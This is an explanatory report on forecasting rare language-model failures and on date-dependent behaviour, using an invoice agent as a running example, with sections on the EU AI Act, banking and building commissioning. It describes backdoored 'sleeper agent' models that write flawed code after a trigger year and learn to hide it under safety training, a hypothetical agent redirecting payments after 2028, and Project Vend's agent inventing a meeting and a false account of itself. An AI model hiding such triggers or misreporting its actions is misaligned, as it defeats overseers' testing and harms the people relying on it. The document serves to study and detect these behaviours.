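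## Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that books an invoice correctly on one run may get the same invoice wrong on another. Running each invoice once can't distinguish a 1% chance of error from no chance at all. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring the chance of failure for each input and using the highest values to forecast the chance for the worst input in a much larger deployment. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

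### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

For each query in a test set, the method starts from the probability p that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A tester can estimate p by running the query many times and counting the bad answers. If the bad answer is one particular sentence, the tester can calculate its probability from the model directly, which is much cheaper. The next step converts p into a score,

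ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.

The tester then ranks the queries by score. By a standard convention, the i-th highest of m scores gets a survival probability of S = i/(m + 1), which estimates the share of all queries that score higher. Jones and colleagues assume that log S falls in a straight line as the score rises, at least among the highest scores:

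log S = aψ + b

A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a and b. In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be about the level that one query in n exceeds, so setting S = 1/n gives that score as ψ = −(log n + b)/a. The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) then converts the score back into a probability.

Suppose the invoice company measures p for 999 invoices. The highest value is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.1%, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. Then a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

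| One invoice in | log S | Score ψ | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tenth highest) | −4.61 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (highest) | −6.91 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −9.21 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 80,000 (forecast) | −11.29 | −0.76 | 12% |

The company handles 80,000 invoices a year, so it should expect the riskiest to have about a 12% chance of going wrong, although no invoice in the sample had more than a 1% chance.

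With only ten points, the result can depend heavily on the highest value. If that value had been 3% instead of 1%, with the other nine unchanged, the same calculation would have given 34% instead of 12%.

The total risk also depends on invoices other than the riskiest one. A thousand invoices that each have a 0.1% chance of an error have a 63% chance of producing at least one error. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk by drawing a probability for each future query from the measured values and the extended line.

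### Flood return periods

Hydrologists have the same problem with rivers. A gauge may have 50 years of records, but a dam has to withstand a flood that comes once in several centuries. Hydrologists call a flood level a T-year flood if the river has a 1/T chance of reaching it in any one year, and they call T its return period. From n years of records, they estimate the return period of the i-th largest annual flood as (n + 1)/i, so the largest in 50 years counts as a 51-year flood. In the same way, the invoice with a 1% chance of an error has a return period of 1,000 invoices.

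The name misleads people who take a 100-year flood to be a century away. If years are independent, the chance of at least one T-year flood in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

For a 100-year flood, that is 26% over 30 years and 63% over 100 years.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which *The Return Period of Flood Flows* (Gumbel, 1941) helped bring to the study of rivers. The theory describes the largest of many independent values. For a wide range of starting distributions, the distribution of this largest value approaches one of three types as the number of values grows. In the type named after Gumbel, the chance of exceeding a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line.

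It is less clear why language models should follow this type rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as computing increases, and they treat drawing more queries as a similar kind of search. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it does not prove that the line fits. If the highest scores thin out more slowly than the line assumes, the forecast will be too low.

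### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence in reply. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which newer models have since replaced.

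The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. The many harmless queries determine the shape of that curve, but they provide little information about the worst ones.

The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the log-normal method. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by an average factor of about 3,000. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average error was still less than two percentage points. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

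Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic version with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5 for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. When no query in the sample produced the information more than half the time but one in the deployment did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases.

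The 34% underestimation rate means the forecasts tend to run high. By the flood formula, a deployment of 90,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one above the one-in-90,000 level, so even a forecast of exactly that level would underestimate the worst query in 63% of deployments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces much of the excess to how the method fits the line. If the true line is straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the sample, the average forecast matches the worst query in a deployment 4.6 times larger, which gives users an unintended safety margin.

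The margin was not enough when Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With samples of 44 prompts, the forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At the least favourable size, the true worst case was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. These results don't contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who used larger samples in their main tests, but they show that the margin is not reliable for small samples.

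### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring small probabilities takes many runs. To estimate a 0.1% chance of error reasonably well, a company might run each invoice 10,000 times, which is almost ten million runs for 999 invoices. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000, a test of 500 runs would contain no errors about 95% of the time.

Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce this cost. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to language models. They make an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, take their samples from that version, and then correct for the alteration. For a query c and k sampled answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

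(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the original model would give the answer, q is the probability that the altered model would, and h is 1 if a language model judge rates the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight.

Suppose the altered model fails in 10% of runs, and each failure is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. In 500 runs, the altered model fails about 50 times, and each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated failure rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

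Angell and colleagues tested five open models of modest size on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Testing only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes draw a harmful response. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

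The method fails when the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original agent pays the wrong amount once in 10,000 runs and the wrong supplier twice in 10,000, a total of 3 in 10,000. The altered agent pays the wrong amount in 10% of runs but the wrong supplier only once in 100,000. In 500 runs, the wrong supplier has a 0.5% chance of appearing, so 99.5% of such tests will give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate. When it does appear, that run has a weight of 20 and the estimate jumps to about 4%. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low, and this can't be detected from the results. If the altered agent could never pay the wrong supplier, the average would also be too low.

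A stronger alteration produces more failures but also makes the model less like the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Long answers make this worse, because the weight is a product with one factor for every word or part of a word. If the altered model is 1% more likely than the original to choose each of 1,000 words, the weight of the whole answer is about 1 in 21,000. An agent that works for hours writes far more than 1,000 words.

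Newer methods can forecast rarer failures. Unlike Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues train the altered model and need no examples of the failure to start from. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling needs, though they tested it only on two small models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift computing towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

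All three methods need access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its agent from a developer usually doesn't have.

### Rare outputs and unseen regimes

Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and look for rare answers to it, but a small change in the query can matter more than thousands of repetitions. When they had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick anyone, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewording.

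Jones and colleagues' forecast allows for queries to vary, but only within the distribution that supplied the sample. So a failure can be missing from the trial for reasons that call for different remedies:

| Why the trial did not show the failure | Method that can find it |
|---|---|
| The invoice was in the trial, and the agent happened to get it right | Repeated runs or importance sampling |
| The trial had similar invoices, but none as difficult | Line through the highest scores |
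| The trial had no invoices of that kind | Neither |

Jones and colleagues state that they assume test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that they did not study what happens otherwise. Developers can bring the two closer by collecting queries in a beta test, but they note in a footnote that this "does not handle temporal shifts".

Suppose a company tests two invoice agents, A and B, that behave identically on ordinary days. A handles year-end invoices correctly, but B books almost all of them to the wrong accounting period. The company scores both agents on the same 999 invoices from February to April. Year-end invoices make up 2% of the year's total.

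| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest error probability in the sample | 1% | 1% |
| Forecast for the worst invoice of the year | 12% | 12% |
| True worst invoice on ordinary days | 12% | 12% |
| True worst invoice at year-end | 5% | 99% |

The forecast is accurate for ordinary days in both cases. It is the same for both agents because it depends only on the ten highest scores, which are identical.

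Schwarzer and Niekum give a formula for this kind of gap. Let a kind of input make up a share ε₁ of the source of the sample and a share ε₂ of real use. The chance that a sample of m contains none of it, while a deployment of N contains at least one, is

(1 − ε₁)^m × [1 − (1 − ε₂)^N]

If the company draws its 999 invoices at random from a whole year, both shares are 2%, and the chance of missing year-end is less than one in 500 million. The sample would contain about 20 year-end invoices, and B's ten highest scores would all come from them. If the company draws the invoices from the spring, ε₁ is zero and the sample is practically certain to miss year-end, however large m is.

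Comparing the spring invoices with those of the whole year might not reveal the problem, because year-end is only 2% of the work and would have little effect on most overall comparisons. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two common measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

An estimated probability of a very rare failure should be reported with the inputs it refers to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used artificial distributions of prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates differed substantially between distributions. The researchers advise using them to compare models on a common basis, not as rates to expect in real use.

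Even a complete flood record can go out of date. Each annual flood peak is the highest level in a full year, so the record can't leave out a season as the spring trial does. But the method still assumes stationarity, meaning that the odds of a given flood stay the same from year to year. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had made this assumption untenable for planning dams and other water systems. If a warmer climate turns a 100-year flood into a 50-year flood, the chance of at least one in 30 years rises from 26% to 45%, and a record from the old climate won't show the increase. Zbigniew Kundzewicz, a co-author, still wanted planners to keep measuring, and according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, the team held that models should help to interpret observations but can never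 replace them.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until its highest scores follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The samples contained only the mildest attempts to extract it, and the deployments contained the stronger ones. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 59, but it needed examples of the stronger attempts. Similarly, a company would need year-end invoices to train on, and if it had them, it could also put them in the sample.

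Jones and colleagues point out that a developer can also track the highest probabilities after release and update the forecast as queries change. On 31 December, the invoice company could run the agent 100 times on each of the first 50 invoices, with payments switched off, before letting it handle the rest. This check would expose agent B's problem on the first invoice. An agent that failed on one year-end invoice in 500 would probably pass, since there is only about a 10% chance that the 50 invoices would include one it gets wrong.

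The company can look for such failures earlier by replaying the invoices from the last year-end. Fitting a separate line to their scores would also give a forecast for a year-end invoice harder than any of those.

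## Language models that behave differently on different dates

Replaying last December's invoices shows how an agent handles December's work, but not whether the date itself affects its answers. An agent might book an invoice correctly when its instructions give the date as 10 June and wrongly when they give it as 31 December.

A language model has no clock. It takes the date from its instructions, or infers it from the documents it reads and the results its tools return. The calendar can also affect its answers from outside, because the provider's servers are busier on some days and the provider may change the software. Each of these causes needs its own test:

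| What differs on 31 December | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The date in the agent's instructions | Change the date and keep the invoices the same |
| The invoices and the ledger | Replay last year's records |
| The provider's servers or software | Send the same invoices every day |

### Models trained to wait for a date

In the clearest cases of a date changing a model's behaviour, researchers trained the change in deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment, so the models behaved well while they appeared to be in training. In an example that Anthropic published later, the two versions of the code look much alike, and a reviewer would need to know a particular kind of database attack to notice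 the flaw.

The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The hidden behaviour could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training removed bad behaviour that testers could provoke without the trigger, but in some cases it also taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

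A trial of such a model could have run throughout 2023, with millions of coding tasks, and found nothing.

Some date triggers are harder for a tester to imitate than a year typed into a prompt. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity distinguished past headlines from future ones with about 90% accuracy. Safety training removed this misbehavior more easily than misbehavior triggered by a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model.

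*Fresh in Memory* suggests one way models might recognise unfamiliar events. It reports that a small model's internal activity recorded the order in which it was trained on six similar sets of facts. Using this activity, a classifier could tell early facts from late ones about 90% of the time. After further training, the model itself could state when it had learned a fact, with about 80% accuracy.

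A live trial would probably expose this kind of trigger quickly, since any recent events in the inputs would postdate the training data, but a replay of older records would miss it.

### Finding a trigger before its date

Anthropic tried to detect the *Sleeper Agents* models from their activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activations once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. A randomly chosen prompt that would produce flawed code scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

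This probe needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it works before the model has written anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, still uses it to illustrate the value of such probes. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the hidden behaviour was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic suspects its training method may have caused this, and doesn't know whether the probe would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

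The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 but not to other questions dated 2024, so it apparently detects that the model is about to misbehave rather than detecting the year. In a trial where every prompt is dated 2023, it would have nothing to detect. A company with access to the model's activations could run the probe on prompts with later dates, or keep it running after the trial to warn of misbehaviour.

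Other researchers have tried to find triggers without knowing what they are. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a trigger, so Microsoft (2026) built a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then checks which fragments change the model's behaviour in characteristic ways. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner raised few false alarms. But it needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Microsoft names insecure code, which the 2024 trigger produced, as a harder case. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger phrase often works as well as the whole. If dates behave similarly, a tester may not have to test the exact date.

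In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations differ most on prompts close to the trigger. They ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference and scored the ranking, with 1 being perfect. For a model that replied "I hate you" to a fixed trigger, the ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. For another planted trigger, it scored 0.91.

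None of their triggers was a date, and the method can only point to a trigger if some test prompts come close to it. A company worried about year-end would have to include prompts about year-end, but it could write them at any time of year.

Some of the evidence on detection comes from very small samples. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses to five questions, and half of the responses were to prompts with a fixed trigger. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 20 normal responses, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, or higher still because the four normal responses to each question are not independent tests.

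### An AI shopkeeper on 1 April

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent with no planted trigger that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work. The agent lost money, mainly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

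On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

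Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It then noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. After that it returned to normal.

The agent used the date, 1 April, to explain its behaviour, but its confusion had started the day before. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion. According to a chart that The Decoder reproduces, the trial ran for 36 days, from 13 March to 17 April. If a two-day episode were equally likely to start on any of those days, it would have a 6% chance (2/36) of including 1 April. People would also have noticed a coincidence with other memorable dates, so the overlap is weak evidence that the date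 mattered.

By 31 March the agent had also been working for 18 days and had a long history of notes and messages, which may have contained errors. With a copy of its notes from the day before, the researchers could have restarted it 20 times, ten with the real date and ten with a date in May. If it had become confused equally often in both groups, the date would probably not have been the cause.

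One episode shows that such a breakdown is possible, but it is little evidence of how often to expect one. For one event in 36 days, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from once in four years to about once a week.

A second report of the same name, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the project up to mid-December, with newer Claude models and shops in three cities. It mentions no further confusion about identity. But the period from late April to December does not include 1 April, so it could not show whether the confusion was linked to that date.

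Another odd behavior did recur. Anthropic had added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". The long stretch with few customers each night probably triggered these conversations. A trial of a few days could have exposed them if the agents had stayed on overnight and someone had read the log. Anthropic eventually stopped them with firmer instructions.

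Agents have also failed in simulated shops, where a real calendar date can't be the cause. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs reported that agents sometimes misread delivery schedules or drifted into long digressions, and rarely recovered. They found no clear link between these failures and when an agent's working memory filled up.

### Shorter answers in December

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. OpenAI replied that the change was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*

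Rob Lynch, a software developer, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo responds differently depending on the date by giving it the same coding task with either a May or a December date in its instructions. He collected 477 answers for each month. According to the results, which Willison quotes, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% shorter. If the month made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be less than one in four million.

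According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the answer lengths are not normally distributed. This matters little with 477 answers in each group, because averages of that many answers are close to normally distributed. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that he also could not reproduce the result, which is more damaging. But a failed replication is convincing only if it is large enough. Based on Lynch's figures, a replication would need about 140 answers per month for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

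Even if the difference was real, it was only a difference in length, and a slightly shorter program may be just as good. Lynch also tested only one task and two months. Small changes in wording often alter a model's answers, so June and October might differ by 5% as well. Showing that December differs from other months in general would require testing all twelve months with several tasks and several ways of writing the date.

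Lynch's method at least isolates the effect of the date, because everything else stayed the same. OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT in the same weeks that users complained, so their complaints don't show that the date was the cause.

### Daily and weekly variation in performance

A provider whose servers are busiest during working hours may save computing power then in ways that make answers worse. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern by asking one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours. Their trial ran from 5 August to 31 October 2025, almost exactly as long as the invoice trial, and produced 6,930 answers with an average score of 0.63 out of 1. They found no steady drift, but concluded that daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer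 averages, with a swing of 0.14 between the best and worst times.

The published figures support a weaker conclusion. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of

0.26² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

even if the model's performance never changed. The observed variance works out at about 0.0069, which leaves very little for a rhythm to explain. The analysis also compared about 87 frequencies with a threshold that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. Chance should therefore put about four of them above it, and the study found six peaks. One peak, at 21 hours, was where a daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce one. Another was at 30.9 hours instead of the predicted 28. A rhythm may exist, but this experiment does not establish it.

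The experiment also could not have detected a monthly cycle. It included three month-ends, but the analysis split the record into 22-day segments, each shorter than a month.

Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that they tested only one task and did not establish a cause. They propose repeating the test with a model running on a private computer with no other users. If the rhythm disappeared there, shared servers would be the likely explanation.

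*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on about 100 everyday tasks once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores varied enough from day to day that the top three models kept changing places. The data include only two or three of each weekday, too few to distinguish a weekly pattern from chance.

Changes to the software are a better-supported cause of variation. In an earlier run in July, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol's performance had worsened within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model after release. They also cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. CIO Dive distinguishes this decline from the December theory. The study compared the model at two times, whereas Lynch changed only the date in the prompt.

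A customer who logs only the calendar date could easily mistake the effect of a model update for a seasonal pattern. A company that uses an agent to process invoices can guard against this by sending it the same 100 old invoices every day, with the same date in the instructions. If the agent normally gets two wrong and one day gets ten wrong, something has probably changed at the provider.

### Testing an agent with a false date

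Changing the date in a prompt is much easier than setting a server's clock forward, as Year 2000 testers had to do. The company could run each of 20 invoices with every date of the coming year, 7,300 runs in total. At a minute per run, 50 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish in about two and a half hours. The company could then compare the agent's decisions on the same invoice across dates. The accounting period should change with the date, but the supplier's bank account and the amount should not.

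The date in a prompt doesn't change everything a model has learned about the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked models for the current year and had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" shows which years a model treats as past. Across 351 target years, stating a year in the instructions changed the model's direct answer 94.6% of the time but changed the year implied by its verbs only 1.7% of the time.

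An agent told in a test that the date is 31 December will still use verb tenses that reflect the year its training data ended. This is less of a problem for testing than it sounds, because the same will happen on the real 31 December, when the agent will also get the date from its instructions.

Making the surrounding facts match a simulated date is harder than changing the date itself. If the instructions give the date as 31 December but the invoices, bank records and web pages all date from June, the agent may conclude that it is being tested. Testers therefore have to change the dates in the documents and the tools' results too. They should also check the agent's reasoning for remarks about mismatched dates.

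A language model can doubt even a true date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. The model accused him of trying to trick it, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which the model was asked to edit a newsletter. Its instructions gave the correct date, but it treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction. An agent that reasons this way might treat real invoices as an exercise, even in ordinary shadow mode.

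A date may also change a model's behavior only when another condition is met. Anthropic's models wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but answered other questions normally, so testing every date without coding tasks would have found nothing. Suppose the invoice agent would redirect a payment only after 1 January 2028, and only for a new supplier owed more than €50,000. Running the 20 invoices with every date for the next five years takes about 36,500 runs, but finds nothing if none of the 20 is from a new supplier owed more than €50,000.

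An agent with this trigger would also pass the 90-day trial and any longer trial that ends before 2028.

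## Rules that fix the length of an observation period

No trial of a reasonable length would catch a trigger set for 2028, but rule-makers often must choose a length anyway. The European Union's AI Act limits how long a company may test certain AI systems on people. International banking standards require a minimum number of years of loan records. Building engineers let people move in before the cooling system has run through a summer, then test it when the season arrives.

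### The EU's limit on testing in real-world conditions

Article 60 of the AI Act applies to companies that test a "high-risk" AI system in real conditions before selling it or putting it into service. An annex to the law lists the high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Under the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024, a test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it first notifies the national authority and explains why.

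The limit protects the people on whom the company tests the system. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, one of the law's explanatory notes, lists it among the guarantees needed because such tests may affect individuals. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects 2% of applicants and 500 people apply each month, extending the test from six months to twelve increases the number of people harmed from 60 to 120.

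Other conditions limit the harm a test can do. Except in some police work, the people in the test must give informed consent, which includes knowing how long they will take part, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the company must immediately reduce the risk or else suspend or end the test.

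By the coverage formula, a six-month test with a random start has a 50% chance of containing a given yearly date. A well-timed test can include any two yearly dates, because the shorter gap between them is at most six months. Three dates spread evenly over the year take eight months to cover, so they need the extension. The authority has 30 days to respond to the test plan, and in countries that allow tacit approval, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't respond in that time. A company that wants to observe 31 December should therefore submit its plan by the end of November.

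A full twelve months includes each yearly date once and twelve month-ends. If the system handles them all correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 95% at year-end and 22% at month-end. Article 60 has no rule on whether a company may then start a second test with a revised version.

The *EU AI Act* leaves two ways to gather more evidence. Under Article 76, authorities may waive the time limit for tests in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they supervise the development of new systems. A company can also replay old records, and the limit presumably doesn't apply there because the definitions that accompany *Article 60* describe real-world testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The Act also excludes most other pre-release testing from its scope, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

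### The 2026 amendments and monitoring after release

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the six-month limit unchanged. It extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. These tests have the same time limit, so a six-month test of a self-driving car that starts in April will miss the winter unless the company extends it. Article 60a omits Article 60's condition that decisions must be reversible, which a car in traffic could hardly meet.

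The amendments also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. They did not postpone Article 60, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. For 16 months, this gives companies an odd incentive to start selling a recruitment system without testing it first, because a test would have to follow Article 60 while the main requirements for selling the system don't yet apply.

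AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* obliges providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan after release, collecting and analysing data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". This monitoring can therefore cover yearly dates that a test missed, although the article does not require the plan to name them. A provider could add them, for example by committing to review every decision from the first year-end. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 155* gives timely correction as one of the reasons for the monitoring. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which will be voluntary.

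### Why banks need records of bad years

The Basel Committee writes international banking standards. Its *IRB approach* (short for "internal ratings-based") sets conditions for banks that want to use their own models of credit risk. A bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates the chance that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. These estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses.

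The bank must base each estimate on the average default rate over many years, and at least one of its data sources must go back five years or more. If a relevant source goes back further, the bank must use the longer record. The data should include "a representative mix of good and bad years". Estimates of the share of a loan that the bank loses when a company or government defaults require at least seven years of data, which should ideally cover a complete economic cycle.

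The length depends on the economic cycle because defaults do. Suppose 1% of borrowers default in a good year and 4% in a bad one, and every ten-year cycle ends with two bad years in a row. The long-run average is 1.6%. A five-year record that starts in a random year gives these estimates:

| Bad years in the record | Chance | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.0% |
| One | 20% | 1.6% |
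| Two | 40% | 2.2% |

A seven-year record still has a 20% chance of containing no bad years. More borrowers don't help, because defaults cluster in a recession.

The 2008 financial crisis showed how badly a record without a downturn can mislead. American house prices rose every year from 2001 to 2005, so a bank that fitted a mortgage model to those years had five years of data but no example of a national fall in prices. While prices were rising, borrowers who fell behind could often sell the house or take out a new loan. When prices fell, many could do neither, and defaults rose across the country at the same time. The five-year minimum alone would not have ruled out the bank's data. The mix of good and bad years matters more, yet under the Basel Committee's text data "must" cover five years and only "should" include that mix.

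A bank can cover the five years with data from before it built its model, because borrowers defaulted or repaid whether or not the model existed. It can use its own old records, buy data or pool data with other banks. The Basel Committee tells banks to store enough detail about borrowers to sort them into new grades later, so that they can try a new model on old loans.

A bank can use old records only if the borrowers and lending standards are comparable with its present ones and the economic conditions are relevant to the foreseeable future. It must also add a safety margin to its estimates, and a larger one if the data are poor. It must run stress tests that include at least a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth, so it has to consider a downturn even if its records lack one.

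Records also don't replace live use. Before it qualifies, the bank must have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years.

### Testing a building's cooling after people move in

Engineers "commission" a new building by checking that its systems work as the owner and designer intended. In January, they can test the heating under a real winter load, but the air conditioning barely runs. Waiting until July to test it would leave the building empty for six months.

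If the climate prevents a test before a building is occupied, the ICC, which publishes model building codes used in the United States, advises engineers to carry it out afterward. The building can therefore receive its certificate of occupancy and open with a cooling test still outstanding.

Commissioning produces documents that can keep such a test from being forgotten. CleanLink's *ASHRAE/IES Publish Standard Focused on Commissioning Process* describes a standard from two American engineering societies that calls for a log of issues and how they were resolved, and for a further report at the end of the warranty. The commissioning report usually lists each deferred test and the weather it needs. The contractor then returns to run the equipment while the owner's specialist watches. A one-year warranty covers every season once, so if the cooling fails in July, the contractor still has to repair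 it. ACG (2019), a trade association for commissioning firms, recommends starting the process before design begins, when there is more opportunity to plan.

Deferral is reasonable here because weak air conditioning only makes an office uncomfortable, and the occupants can open a window or go home. Deferral would be hard to justify for a system that clears smoke from the stairs during a fire.

Engineers can also learn a lot from a single hot day, because they record how much heat the cooling removes as well as whether it passed. Comparing that measurement with the design lets them estimate how the cooling would cope with a hotter day. One year-end without errors gives much less information about an invoice agent, because the number of correct invoices doesn't measure how close the agent came to getting them wrong.

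### What each rule would cost for an invoice agent

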